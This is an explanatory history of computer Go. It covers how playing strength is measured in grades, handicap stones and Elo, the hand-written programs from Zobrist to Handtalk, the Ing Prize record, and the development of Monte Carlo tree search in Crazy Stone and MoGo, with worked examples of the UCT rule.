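# Computer Go from the first programs to AlphaGo, and how the forecasts of its success fared

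## The game of Go and how playing strength is measured

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence research that deals with programs that play Go, a two-player board game that began in China thousands of years ago. Researchers sketched the first programs in the 1960s, and for the next forty years or so nothing they built could beat a good club player. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by the London company Google DeepMind, beat a professional without a handicap, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. A much-quoted 2014 estimate had put success about ten years away. Readers can check such forecasts against dated records of the programs' partial progress, but they first need to know what made Go hard for computers and what units people used to measure that progress.

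### The rules

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a board of 19 by 19 lines, which has 361 intersections. Black goes first. Stones never move once placed, but a player captures an enemy stone, or a connected chain of them, by occupying the last empty point next to it. In some positions the players could recapture a single stone from each other forever, so the ko rule forbids a move that restores the position from before the opponent's last move. The game ends when both players pass, and the player with the higher score wins. Each player scores the empty points their stones surround, called territory, plus either their stones on the board (Chinese rules) or the prisoners they have taken (Japanese rules). The choice of rules seldom changes who wins. Moving first is an advantage, so White receives compensation points called komi. Komi was 7½ in AlphaGo's matches,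 and the half-point rules out a draw.

Under the capture rule, the opponent can never capture a group of stones that encloses two separate empty points, because that would take two moves at once. Players call such a group alive. A group that cannot reach that state is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

### Why chess methods failed

A classical chess program searches possible moves and replies to some depth, then scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a rule that rates a position without playing the game to its end. Alpha-beta search reduces the computation by skipping lines that cannot change the choice of move. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a handcrafted evaluation function.

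The usual explanation for why this failed in Go is the number of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10^124 possible sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go. No computer can search that many sequences in either game, so these totals explain less than a comparison over a few moves. Four moves ahead, there are about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go, some 2,600 times as many.

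Evaluation was probably the bigger obstacle. In chess, a pawn is worth one point, a rook five and a queen nine, and the side that is well ahead on points usually wins. Counting them takes almost no time, so a program can do it for millions of positions and add corrections for factors such as the king's safety. Nothing comparable works in Go. All stones are alike, and because the players take turns placing them, the count stays nearly level until a capture. Even captures are a poor guide, since a good player will give up a few stones for a larger gain elsewhere. Counting territory is not much better, because few areas have firm borders for a large part of the game. Who owns an area depends on which groups in it are alive, and that can depend on a long sequence of exact moves. A stone that looks idle early on may also decide a fight a hundred moves later.

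Romstad (2005), in *Semi-OT Go programming*, a message to a forum of chess programmers, argued that the main difficulty in both Go and shogi (Japanese chess) was writing an accurate evaluation function, not the large number of moves. Müller (2017), in *Computer Go*, gave a similar account of the period before AlphaGo. Programmers could use Go knowledge to pick out promising moves, but they considered it "hopeless" for evaluating positions.

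There is some evidence for this view in how the programs responded to faster hardware. Nick Wedd, who kept a public list of games between humans and programs, observed in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* that from about 2000 to 2006 extra processor power did little for Go programs, while chess programs could use it to read ever deeper. The number of moves alone would not predict that. With 35 moves per position, a doubling of speed buys about a fifth of a move of extra depth, and with 250 it buys about an eighth. That should have slowed Go programs down relative to chess programs, not stopped them. If the score at the end of the search is unreliable, though, reaching it a little deeper in the tree gains little. (A finished game of Go is easy to score, and the programs of 2006 and after made good use of that.)

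### Grades, stones and ratings

Amateur players hold kyu grades, which count down from 30 for an absolute beginner to 1, and then dan grades, which count up from 1 to about 6 or 7. The difference between two amateurs' grades sets the handicap. When a 3-dan plays a 1-dan, the weaker player puts two stones on the board before play starts, and each should then win about half the games. Professionals have a separate scale from 1p to 9p, with much smaller steps. Handicaps helped people track progress in computer Go, because a program with no chance in an even game (one without handicap stones) could still show improvement by needing fewer stones.

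The other kind of scale is the Elo rating, a number for each player such that the difference between two players gives the expected share of wins. For player A against player B the formula is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

where R stands for the rating. Suppose A is 230 points stronger. The exponent is −230/400 = −0.575, ten to that power is about 0.266, and 1/1.266 comes to 0.79, so A should win 79% of the games. Silver and colleagues use exactly this gap, and equate it roughly with one amateur dan on KGS, an online Go server. (The formula as they print it has the natural exponential where the power of ten should be, which would give 64%; only the base-10 version yields their own 79%.)

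Only differences between ratings are meaningful on such a scale. Silver and colleagues anchored theirs to a rating of 2,908 for Fan Hui, the professional whom AlphaGo beat in October 2015. The match list at computer-go.info gives him 2,759, a European rating. The European Go Federation (EGF) sets 1 dan at 2,100 and spaces the amateur grades 100 points apart. To fit real results, its formula in the years before AlphaGo gave a 100-point gap different winning chances at different strengths. A 20-kyu had about a 38% chance of beating someone one grade stronger, a 1-dan about 27%, and a player at the top of the amateur range about 19%. In ordinary Elo points, those chances correspond to gaps of roughly 87, 174 and 249.

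So a grade, or a stone, is worth more Elo at higher levels. The AlphaGo paper's tournament fits this pattern. Given four handicap stones with komi still in force, which amounts to three free moves, the program Pachi (2 dan on KGS) gained 458 Elo points and the stronger Crazy Stone (6 dan) gained 597, or about 153 and 199 per free move. This matters when extending a trend, because steady progress of one stone a year is a straight line in stones but curves upward in Elo.

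KGS ranked programs as it ranked people, by the results of their games against other users of the server. Such a rank is based on many games, whereas an exhibition match may consist of one. However, the games were often very fast. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, the program Zen reached 6 dan in 2012 playing at 15 seconds a move. A rank earned at that speed doesn't show how well a program would play against a person with an hour or two on the clock.

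### Wedd's conversion rules

To plot all the games on his list in one chart, Wedd had to convert each result to a single number. His rules at computer-go.info assume that a stone is worth the same at every level of play. One amateur grade equals one stone, and one professional grade equals a third of a stone. The rules set 1p at amateur 6⅓ dan, so 9p equals amateur 9 dan. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½ stones.

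In a game without komi, Black's advantage from moving first is worth about half a move, because the lead changes hands with every turn. Two handicap stones add one more move, for a total of one and a half, and each further stone adds another.

In March 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9p, with four handicap stones. Takemiya counts as 9 dan and the four stones count as 3½, so a 5½ dan program would have had an even chance of winning. One game cannot establish that Zen was that strong, so Wedd allows a margin of one stone and concludes that it is "slightly improbable" that Zen was weaker than 4½ dan. If a player one grade stronger wins 79% of games, a 4½ dan program would still have won about one time in five. That June, Joanne Missingham, a 6p (8 dan by the same rules), beat Zen at four stones, which makes a strength above 5½ dan slightly improbable. Together the two games suggest that Zen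 was around 5 dan, one grade below its rank on KGS.

The professional end of the scale is open to dispute, as a comparison with the European one shows.

| Rank | Amateur dan by the rules at computer-go.info | EGF rating | EGF rating as amateur dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dan | 6 | 2600 | 6 |
| 1p | 6⅓ | 2700 | 7 |
| 2p | 6⅔ | 2730 | 7.3 |
| 9p | 9 | 2940 | 9.4 |

Using the European figures, Zen's win over Takemiya converts to 5.9 dan instead of 5.5, a tolerable difference. A worse problem is that professionals keep the highest rank, 9p, when their play declines, so it covers both the best player in the world and retired champions. Amateur grades also differ between countries and drift over time. When the European federation corrected its ratings for deflation, the *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* gave the example of a 1-kyu player who gained 76 points and became a 1-dan without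 playing a game.

Wedd acknowledges further weaknesses in that the hardware ranged from two-core laptops to the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui, and he treated national and online grades as if they were interchangeable. His worked example also contains a small error. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals, whom he rates at 6 dan, each gave the program Handtalk 11 stones, and two of them lost. He converts this to 6 kyu, but his rule gives 5½ kyu because it includes a half-stone that he left out.

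Another Handtalk result from that year changes the estimate by far more than half a grade. Müller's *Computer Go Game Records* lists an exhibition game in which Janice Kim, a 1p, gave the program 25 stones and won by a few points. The same conversion would make Handtalk no better than about 19 kyu, more than thirteen grades below the other result. Wedd's chart leaves this game out because it excludes handicaps of 18 stones or more, but other games can be affected by the same cause, which is that people can learn a program's weaknesses. Computer-go.info warns that someone who plays the same program persistently may improve by nine stones or more against it. This is less of a problem from 2008 on, when the leading programs chose their moves partly at random and became harder to lead into a known blunder. The conversions for the later years are probably accurate to within a stone or two if several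 games give similar results, but those for the 1990s are much rougher.

### Three different targets

A Go program can be judged against three separate targets: beating some professional in an even game, beating a top professional in a match, and being reliably stronger than every human. Forecasts often treated "beat a professional" and "beat the best humans" as the same event.

By Wedd's rules, a 9p is 2⅓ stones stronger than a 2p such as Fan Hui, which is a large gap for a program to close. Winning a match against a champion is also harder than winning one of its games. A program with a 30% chance in each game has an 83% chance of winning at least one game out of five, but only a 16% chance of winning a best-of-five match. Being reliably stronger is harder still, since a program needs a lead of about 510 Elo points over the best player in the world to win 95% of their games.

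AlphaGo met all three targets in under two years. It beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Müller records that it then won all 60 of its fast games against many top players in January 2017, and in May beat Ke Jie, then first in the world rankings, 3–0. Zen's results could have fulfilled a forecast that a program would beat a professional, but not a forecast that it would beat the best. In 2016 it won an even game against Cho Chikun, a 9p, but lost the three-game series, and in March 2017 it lost two of its three games against leading professionals from China, Korea and Japan.

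The wording also matters for AlphaGo's reputation for being early. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought the feat was at least a decade away, and by this they meant defeating a professional of any rank without a handicap.

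## Hand-written programs and the unclaimed Ing Prize, 1965 to 2006

Three years before Albert Zobrist wrote what was probably the first working Go program, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that Go would be harder to program than chess. In his magazine article *The Mystery of Go*, Good (1965) named two ways to make a computer play a reasonable game: formalise the principles of good strategy, or design a program that learns. The first was difficult because good players could not state their principles exactly. They call a move good because it looks influential or keeps the initiative, and bad because it is too timid or too close to the enemy. Someone would have to turn such judgements into numbers before a computer could use them, and Good saw hardly any progress towards that. Nearly all Go programmers of the next forty years still took the first approach.

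The British Go Association knows of two programs begun before Good wrote, one by D. Lefkovitz from 1960 and one by H. Remus that was only partly complete in 1962, but it has found no details of either.

### Zobrist's influence function

Zobrist wrote his program in 1968 as part of a doctoral thesis on pattern recognition. He was interested in how people see scattered objects as a few larger wholes. Go players do this constantly, because stones that do not touch can still work together as a group. To find the groups, his program spread numbers outwards from the stones. *Complex Preprocessing for Pattern Recognition* calls this step "smearing" and compares it to the flow of heat. Go programmers came to call this kind of calculation an influence function.

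The arrays he printed fit a simple rule. A black stone starts at 50, a white stone at −50 and an empty point at 0. In each pass, every point gains 1 for each neighbour (up, down, left or right) that has a positive number and loses 1 for each neighbour that has a negative one. There are four passes. With two black stones and one white stone on a board of 5 by 5, the rule gives these numbers:

```
Stones         After one pass          After four passes

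. . . . .      0    1    0    0    0     6    8    3   -2   -4
. B . . .      1   50    1   -1    0     8   61    4   -6   -7
. . . W .      0    2   -1  -50   -1     9   11    3  -58   -8
. B . . .      1   50    1   -1    0     8   61    4   -6   -7
. . . . .      0    1    0    0    0     6    8    3   -2   -4
```

The point in the centre has one occupied neighbour, the white stone, so its value is −1 after the first pass. By then its neighbours above, below and to the left are positive, and only the white stone is negative, so the second pass brings it to −1 + 3 − 1 = 1. It stays on Black's side from then on. At the end, positive numbers fill the three columns on the left without a gap. The program therefore treats the two black stones as one group, and it places the border between the players wherever a positive number lies next to a negative one.

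This is a fair first impression of the position, but it leaves out the most important question, which is whether the white stone on the right can live. White gets ten points there either way, even though the whole board belongs to Black if Black can kill the stone.

Influence was one of twelve such arrays, and the program chose its moves by matching small patterns against them. In an example from Shyu's doctoral thesis, *Joseki Search, Parallel Computation and Computer Go* (1993), a pattern with a black stone on one point, an empty point next to it and a safe black stone on the far side of the corner they form gives the empty point a score of 500. The program tried every pattern at every position, rotation and reflection, added up the scores and played on the point with the highest total. It also searched up to three moves ahead, within a small area, for captures and for ways to connect or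 cut chains. Shyu rates the program at 31 or 32 kyu on a scale that starts at 35, about the level of a person who has played 15 to 20 games. *History*, a page on an enthusiast's site about small-board Go, records that the program won two games and lost two against a colleague of Zobrist's.

### Look-ahead with a goal

Jon Ryder's program of 1971 also used influence, which faded exponentially with distance from a stone, but it did more to narrow down the moves. By Shyu's account, it first scored every legal move on 35 properties. One was whether the move left an enemy chain with only two liberties, the empty points next to a chain that the opponent must fill to capture it. For the fifteen best moves, it then read out possible captures. It normally considered four moves at each step, or two after the tenth step, and stopped once it had looked at fifty positions or the chain had more than five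 liberties. Finally, it added an estimate of the whole position based on 34 more measures, such as the number of endangered groups, but it still lost to a novice.

Two years later, Jon Diamond's program in London played Jack Davies's in Cambridge in the first match between Go programs, though they never finished the game. Diamond's was probably the first Go program to use alpha-beta search. The British Go Association estimates its strength at 20 to 25 kyu.

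Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox started on a program in 1972 and reported on a version called Interim.2 in 1978. Its look-ahead worked on narrow goals, such as saving a chain or cutting two chains apart, rather than looking for the best move on the board. Such a goal is either met or not, so the search needs no general evaluation function. The search is also much smaller, because only a few moves near the stones involved affect the result. Reading ten moves ahead with three candidates at each turn means 3^10 = 59,049 sequences, compared with about 10^24 for the 250 candidates on the whole board.

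The method cannot compare goals. Interim.2 dealt with this by running its routines in a fixed order: urgent local problems, standard corner play, attack and defence of chains, strengthening its own groups, attacking the enemy's, and so on down to the endgame. A fixed order can put a small urgent problem ahead of a much larger gain elsewhere, and deciding which of several local matters is worth most is a large part of playing Go well.

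The program beat a 22-kyu player, according to the British Go Association. Shyu ranks a later version at about 15 kyu, which takes a person at least four to nine months of serious study to reach. Both could be right, since a program that beats a 22-kyu player may be much stronger than 22 kyu. A seven-grade gap between two accounts of nearly the same program is typical of the period.

### The programs of the 1980s and 1990s

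In the 1980s the programs moved to home computers and regular tournaments began. Wilcox's next program, Nemesis, won one of the first of these tournaments, in 1984, and was the first program to enter a tournament for humans. Mark Boon's Goliath, Ken Chen's Go Intellect and David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go followed later in the decade. Handtalk, by Chen Zhixing in China, and Go4++, by Michael Reiss in England, led the field for much of the 1990s.

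Shyu describes step by step how Go Intellect worked, and most of its parts appear in some form in the other programs. Go Intellect first sorted the stones into solidly connected chains, sets of chains that the opponent could not separate, and looser groups held together by influence, and it stored dozens of facts about each group. About twenty move generators, most with a single purpose such as attacking a weak group, could then propose moves and give each a value. Two pattern libraries proposed more. The program added up the values for each move, using weights its author had chosen, and checked the leading moves for obvious blunders. If one move was well ahead, the program played it. Otherwise it compared the top few by looking ahead up to six steps, with at most six or seven choices at each step, for a maximum of about 118,000 sequences.

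Many of the stored patterns were joseki, standard corner sequences that give both players a fair local result. Wilcox's Nemesis could recognise a joseki from the position alone, even if the players had reached it by an unusual order of moves. It also computed the smallest rectangle containing the whole sequence, to check which other stones might interfere. But whether a joseki is a good choice depends on the rest of the board, and Nemesis had no way to evaluate that. A program with thousands of stored joseki could therefore regularly choose the wrong one.

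These programs were best at reading out captures. According to a 1997 description at nippon.zaidan.info, apparently of Many Faces, the program searched about 10,000 positions a second, to a maximum depth of 80 moves. Beyond the first five moves or so, it tried only one or two alternatives at each step. Searching that deep is feasible because many captures are forced. In a ladder, for instance, one player chases a chain diagonally across the board, and each side has only one sensible move at a time.

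Judging whether a larger group could live was harder. For this the same program used fixed rules about eye space, room to run and possible connections to place each group in one of 23 classes of strength. It then divided up the empty areas by influence and added up the score. An error in one group could ruin the total. Under Japanese rules, a group of ten stones around five empty points is worth 5 points to its owner if it is alive and 25 to the opponent if it is dead, counting the ten prisoners and the fifteen points that become empty. This 30-point difference is enough to decide most games.

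GNU Go, a free program first published in 1989, shows how programmers repaired the weakness in Zobrist's method. It first reads out which chains are in danger of capture, then calculates influence starting from the live stones. It also distinguishes firm territory from weaker claims to an area. The quality of the resulting map depends on the earlier reading and rules, so the original difficulty remains in another part of the program.

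Less is known about the rules inside Handtalk, which was a commercial product. It had the best results of the decade, winning the most important annual tournament in 1993, 1995, 1996 and 1997, according to the University of Alberta's *Computer Go Tournament Results*. Fotland's site, Smart Games, reports that the programs that came first and second at a Tokyo tournament in 1998 later lost their places for plagiarising Handtalk.

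Such a program improved only when someone noticed a mistake, worked out the reason and wrote a rule against it. There were few people to do this. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) finds that most Go programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups. A new rule could also make the program worse, because the program added the values together, so a rule that corrected one kind of position changed the totals in many others.

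### The Ing Prize

The annual tournament that Handtalk kept winning belonged to the Ing Foundation of Taiwan, which also offered by far the largest prizes in computer Go. Nick Wedd, at computer-go.info, dates the series from 1985 to 2000, and a University of Alberta table lists an Ing contest for each of those years, but the British Go Association gives 1987 to 2001. In the later years, the top program won 200,000 Taiwanese dollars, or about US$7,000. The winner could then play three young humans, typically trainee professionals in their early teens, for a further prize.

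This challenge offered larger prizes for winning with fewer handicap stones. The first prize was 100,000 Taiwanese dollars for winning two games out of three with 17 stones. Once a program had won it, the next was 150,000 at 15 stones, followed by 200,000 at 13, 250,000 at 11 and 400,000 at 9. From there the handicap fell one stone at a time and the prizes rose steeply, up to 40 million (between 1.3 and 1.5 million US dollars at 1990s exchange rates) for winning four out of seven even games. Fotland writes at Smart Games that the opponent for the top prize had to be a leading professional.

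Wedd's list at computer-go.info has the following challenge games:

| Year | Program | Handicap stones | Human side | Games won by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Goliath | 17 | a 16-year-old 6 dan | 0 of 1 |
| 1991 | Goliath | 17 | three young 5 dans | 3 of 3 |
| 1991 | Goliath | 15 | three young 5 dans | 0 of 3 |
| 1993 | Handtalk | 15 | three 12-year-old 3 dans | 1 of 3 |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | 15 | three top youth players | 0 of 3 |
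| 1995 | Handtalk | 15 | youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 13 | youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 1996 | Handtalk | 11 | three young players | 0 of 3 |
| 1997 | Handtalk | 11 | three trainees | 2 of 3 |
| 1998 | Many Faces | 9 | three trainees | 0 of 3 |
| 1999 | Go4++ | 9 | three trainees | 0 of 3 |
| 2000 | Wulu | 9 | three trainees | 0 of 3 |

The offer expired in 2000. Programs had won the four prizes for handicaps of 11 stones and above, worth 700,000 Taiwanese dollars in total. The other ten, worth 80.5 million, went unclaimed.

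Grace reads this record as progress of slightly under one stone a year, with jumps. The figure depends on where the series ends. The handicap fell from 17 stones in 1991 to 11 in 1997, exactly one stone a year, but counting the three failures that followed lowers the rate to two-thirds of a stone. The jumps are less reliable than the average. As Grace points out, the record could only move in steps of two stones, so steady progress would also have looked uneven. Luck added to the unevenness because the matches were so short. A program with a one-in-three chance of winning each game wins a best-of-three match 26% of the time, and Handtalk won all three of its prizes by two games to one.

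The opponents also varied in strength. The 3 dans of 1993 were two grades below the 5 dans Goliath had played, and three below the 6-dan level usual for trainees. The apparent progress between 1991 and 1997 totalled six stones, but the strength of the opponents used to measure it could vary by three.

But the standstill after 1997 looks real. If the best programs had needed 10 stones by then, one more than they got, they would have won about a third of their games, based on European rating figures for a player one grade too weak at that level. Their chance of losing all nine games would have been (2/3)^9, or 2.6%. More likely, they were still at least two stones short.

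### Beating a program by studying it

All these results came from games against people who hardly knew the programs. The children who lost to Handtalk in 1995 had played it only once before. But Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur who had played it many times to look for weaknesses, gave it a 20-stone handicap in 1998 and won.

By Wedd's conversion rules, Handtalk's win over the children at 13 stones puts it at 7½ kyu, if they were 6 dan, while its loss to Gailly puts it at 24½ kyu, 17 grades weaker. The exact gap is uncertain because Wedd gives Gailly's handicap as 20 stones in his introduction at computer-go.info, but his table lists 17 for Handtalk and 20 for Go4++. With 17 stones, the gap is still 14 grades. Gailly also played the version on sale to the public, which may have been weaker than the tournament version. Wedd thinks Gailly's preparation mattered more, and that seems right, since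 a weaker version is unlikely to account for so many grades.

In August 1998 Martin Müller, a 5 dan, gave Many Faces 29 stones and won, which would also put it at 24½ kyu. Müller had written a competing program, Explorer, and knew how such programs went wrong. Many Faces won the Ing tournament that November.

Hand-written programs were vulnerable to this treatment because they repeated their mistakes. If a rule was wrong about a certain shape, it was wrong in every game, and an opponent who found the shape could set it up on purpose, in several places on the board if necessary. Human players have weaknesses too, but they notice them after losing the same way a few times.

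The strength of a 1990s program therefore depended on its opponent. It might play like a 7-kyu against a stranger, but like a person in their first weeks of the game against someone who had studied the program. Ordinary rated games would at least have shown its average strength, but few programs played any. Fotland told Grace that this is why strength figures from before the programs joined KGS are poor. Anyone extending a trend from these years has to decide which kind of opponent to count, and that choice changes the estimated strength by more than ten years of progress at Grace's rate.

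### Faster computers, same strength

There was no Ing challenge after 2000, and the evidence from then on is even thinner. Two games played by Many Faces allow a rough comparison. With 15 handicap stones, it beat a Korean trainee in March 2001 and a 13-year-old in Japan, whom Wedd tentatively rates at 6 dan, in October 2005. Fotland says the boy was nervous in front of an audience and played too safely. Two games prove little, but they show no sign of the four or five stones of improvement that Grace's rate would predict. The British Go Association says that programs were still improving in 2006, but more slowly, and that faster processors did not help because the best programs' algorithms scaled badly, if at all.

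The design of the programs explains why. If processor speed doubled every two years, processors became about eight times faster between 2000 and 2006. A look-ahead with seven choices at each step could then go one step deeper, which gains little while the evaluation at the end is unreliable. Local reading had little to gain either. It already followed forced captures for dozens of moves, and it often failed because the right move was not among the one or two it considered, which extra speed alone did not correct. To use the extra time, the programmer would have had to widen the search or write better rules, and writing rules was slow work for one or two people.

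The end of the Ing money might also have slowed progress, but it can't be the main reason, because programs improved quickly from 2006 on without any comparable prize. That year, programs began to judge positions by random playouts, a new method that benefited greatly from faster computation. Grace cites a 2008 experiment with two such programs, MoGo and the weaker FatMan, in which each doubling of computation added something like 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at the top of the range. In the middle of the range, a program won about 65% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power.

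## Crazy Stone, MoGo and Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 to 2009

By 2006 the idea of judging a Go position by random playouts was already thirteen years old. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) described Gobble, a program that contained almost nothing about Go beyond the rules. To choose a move, it played several hundred nearly random games from the current position to the end, scored each one, and took the move whose games had gone best on average. Brügmann, a physicist in Munich, added one rule that the program must never fill its own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive). Without that rule, no group would survive a random game, and the games would never finish.

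Gobble's games were only partly random. Each side kept a list of moves, ranked by their average result so far, and played from the top of the list with some random swaps. The swaps became rarer as the calculation went on, a technique from physics called simulated annealing. If Black played on a point at any stage of a game, the result counted towards Black's average for that point, so one game updated the averages for dozens of moves.

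On the small 9 by 9 board, Gobble reached about 25 kyu. After 10,000 games from the empty board, it valued the centre at about 5 points for Black and the corners at 1 or 2. This preference for the centre is sound on a small board, and nobody had programmed it in. But the scores of random games vary a lot, and the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. Brügmann calculated that if scores fluctuate by 100 points, it takes about 10,000 games to find a move's value to within one point, and his PC took about a minute to play several hundred.

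The idea then went almost unused for nine years. In Paris, Bruno Bouzy had been improving a hand-written program, Indigo, by correcting its worst faults each year, which he reports became more and more difficult. In 2002 he tried random games instead, in a program called Olga, and Bernard Helmstetter wrote a similar one called Oleg. In *Developments on Monte Carlo Go*, they found that they could drop the simulated annealing with no clear loss. Their 2 GHz computers played 7,000 to 10,000 random games a second on the small board, so the 10,000 games Brügmann wanted now took a second or so instead of perhaps twenty minutes.

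On the 9 by 9 board, Olga and Oleg were about as good as Indigo, into which Bouzy had put a lot of Go knowledge. GNU Go still beat them by more than 30 points a game, and on the full board it won a seven-game match against Oleg by an average of 83 points.

Oleg gained almost 13 points a game when it played 10,000 random games per move instead of 1,000, but only 3 more when it played 100,000. The extra games gave a more exact estimate of how well a move does against an opponent who replies at random, which real opponents don't do. Bouzy and Helmstetter therefore tried looking two moves ahead, taking the opponent's best reply to each move. Both programs got slightly worse, because the reply with the best average is often just the one with the luckiest random games. If eleven moves are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest of the eleven estimates will be 1.58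 too high on average.

### Growing a tree from playouts

Rémi Coulom, in Lille, found a way round this with Crazy Stone, which won the 9 by 9 gold medal at the 2006 Computer Olympiad in Turin. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) describes how the program combined look-ahead and random games, rather than treating them as separate stages. Crazy Stone stored the first moves of its random games as a tree and used the results so far to choose which branch the next game should follow.

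Bouzy had also tried growing a tree, but his method permanently discarded moves whose first results were poor. Coulom pointed out that a move can look bad until the search finds the strong follow-up that justifies it. Crazy Stone instead gave each move a share of the playouts based on its chance of being better than the current favourite. Suppose a move is 5 points behind and both estimates have a standard error of 5 points. Coulom's formula gives it about 0.3 playouts for each one the favourite gets. If the standard errors fall to 2 points and the move is still 5 points behind, it gets 0.05, plus a small constant that keeps its share above zero.

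He also had to decide what value to pass up the tree. A plain average of all playouts is too low, because it includes the bad moves, while the value of the best move is too high for the reason Bouzy and Helmstetter had found. In tests with 128 playouts, the average was 3.3 points too low and the maximum 37 points too high. Crazy Stone used a mixture that moved from the average towards the value of the best move as playouts accumulated.

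Later in 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences published a simpler rule, UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), which they had developed for planning problems in general. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* starts from the problem of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best and others that might be better. UCT treats the choice of move at each position in the tree as the same problem. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with enough playouts, UCT settles on the best move. Coulom adopted it too. His slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, show the UCT rule with plain averages in place of his own mixture.

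Monte Carlo tree search, the name for this family of methods, repeats four steps thousands or millions of times before each move:

1. **Select.** Start at the current position and follow the tree downwards, choosing a move at each position by a rule such as UCT, until the line leaves the stored tree.
2. **Expand.** Add the new position to the tree.
3. **Play out.** Continue from there with fast, partly random moves until the game is over.
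4. **Update.** Record the win or loss at every position on the path back to the start, and forget the moves of the playout.

The program can stop searching whenever its time runs out. It then usually plays the move with the most wins or the most visits, not the one with the highest win percentage. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) compares a move that won 7 of 10 playouts with one that won 65,000 of 100,000. The second has a lower win percentage but is much safer.

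### The UCT rule

In the selection step, UCT picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c · √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of playouts that have gone through the move, w is how many of these the player choosing the move has won, N is the number of playouts that have gone through the position as a whole, ln is the natural logarithm, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The fraction w/n is the share of wins so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the move gets more visits and slowly grows again while the program tries other moves. An untried move has n = 0 and counts as infinitely urgent, so in the basic version every move gets at least one playout.

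Take a position with 100 playouts divided among three moves:

| Move | Wins / visits | Share of wins | √(ln N / n) | Total with c = 1 | Total with c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 / 60 | 0.55 | 0.277 | 0.827 | **0.605** |
| B | 15 / 30 | 0.50 | 0.392 | 0.892 | 0.578 |
| C | 4 / 10 | 0.40 | 0.679 | **1.079** | 0.536 |

With c = 1 the program tries C, which has the worst results but the fewest playouts. If C then loses four playouts in a row, its total drops to 0.86 and the program switches to B. With c = 0.2 the program stays with A. A high c spreads the playouts over many moves, while a low c concentrates them on the current favourite, at the risk of missing a better move that lost its first few playouts by chance.

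The same rule chooses the opponent's replies, with w counting the opponent's wins, and this corrects the worst fault of random games. The Chessprogramming wiki's *UCT* page explains that a losing move can score very well if only one or two replies refute it. Suppose Black has a move that loses to one reply and wins against the other 49. Against random replies, it wins 98% of the time. In a tree search, White keeps winning nearly all the playouts that follow the one good reply, so the program tries that reply more often than the others. In an idealised case where White wins every playout after the good reply and loses all the others, UCT with c = 1 brings Black's average down to about 28% after 1,000 visits and 4% after 10,000. Plain averages thus approach the result of correct play if the program has time to find the right replies.

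### Doing without an evaluation function

Hand-written programs had to decide in the middle of the game which groups were alive. With playouts, a program can wait until the board is full. By then a dead group has usually been captured, and the program can count what remains. Nobody has to specify what makes a group strong, because a strong group is one that survives most of the playouts. Both sides play badly in a playout, but the better position still wins more often as long as their mistakes roughly balance.

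Crazy Stone also gave some evidence on whether evaluation or the number of moves had been the main obstacle. The number of moves cannot explain why chess methods had also failed to beat experienced players on a 9 by 9 board, where, as Coulom noted, Go has fewer possible positions than chess and about as many legal moves per turn.

Coulom was more cautious about the full board, for which he thought a tree search over the whole game "does not seem reasonable". MoGo proved him wrong within about a year by winning the 19 by 19 tournament at the 2007 Computer Olympiad. Computer-go.info credits the original program to Sylvain Gelly and Yizao Wang, with ideas from Rémi Munos and help from Coulom.

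MoGo made its playouts less random. After each move, it compared the area around the new stone with a small set of three-by-three patterns and answered with a matching move if it found one. Such programs also give priority to capturing a chain or saving one from immediate capture. These rules are much easier to write than an evaluation function because they do not have to estimate who is ahead. They slow the program somewhat, but a playout in which both sides answer obvious threats is more informative about the position. In 1993, Brügmann had suggested putting patterns into the random games.

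MoGo's other improvement, rapid action value estimation (RAVE), also built on an idea from Gobble. On the full board a program has up to 361 moves to compare, so 3,610 playouts give each move only ten results. A win rate near one half then has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, far too large to rank the moves. RAVE keeps a second win rate for each point, counting every playout in which the player took that point at any later stage. A player ends up with a stone on roughly half the points, so the same 3,610 playouts give about 1,800 results for each point, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

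This second statistic is precise but biased, since a move that is good now may be worthless fifty moves later, after a capture has changed the area. When Bouzy and Helmstetter used such a shortcut for all decisions, Olga ran about 25 times faster but scored almost 14 points a game worse. RAVE limits the effect of this bias by giving the shared statistic less weight as a move accumulates playouts of its own.

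### What more computing power bought

Crazy Stone's first results suggested that it would play better on faster machines. Against GNU Go, it won 25% of its games with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. Four times the computation therefore gained it about 90 Elo points, but this estimate is based on only 100 games at each setting. The margins that Coulom gives as 95% confidence intervals are single standard errors, so the true intervals are about twice as wide and the whole gain could be due to chance.

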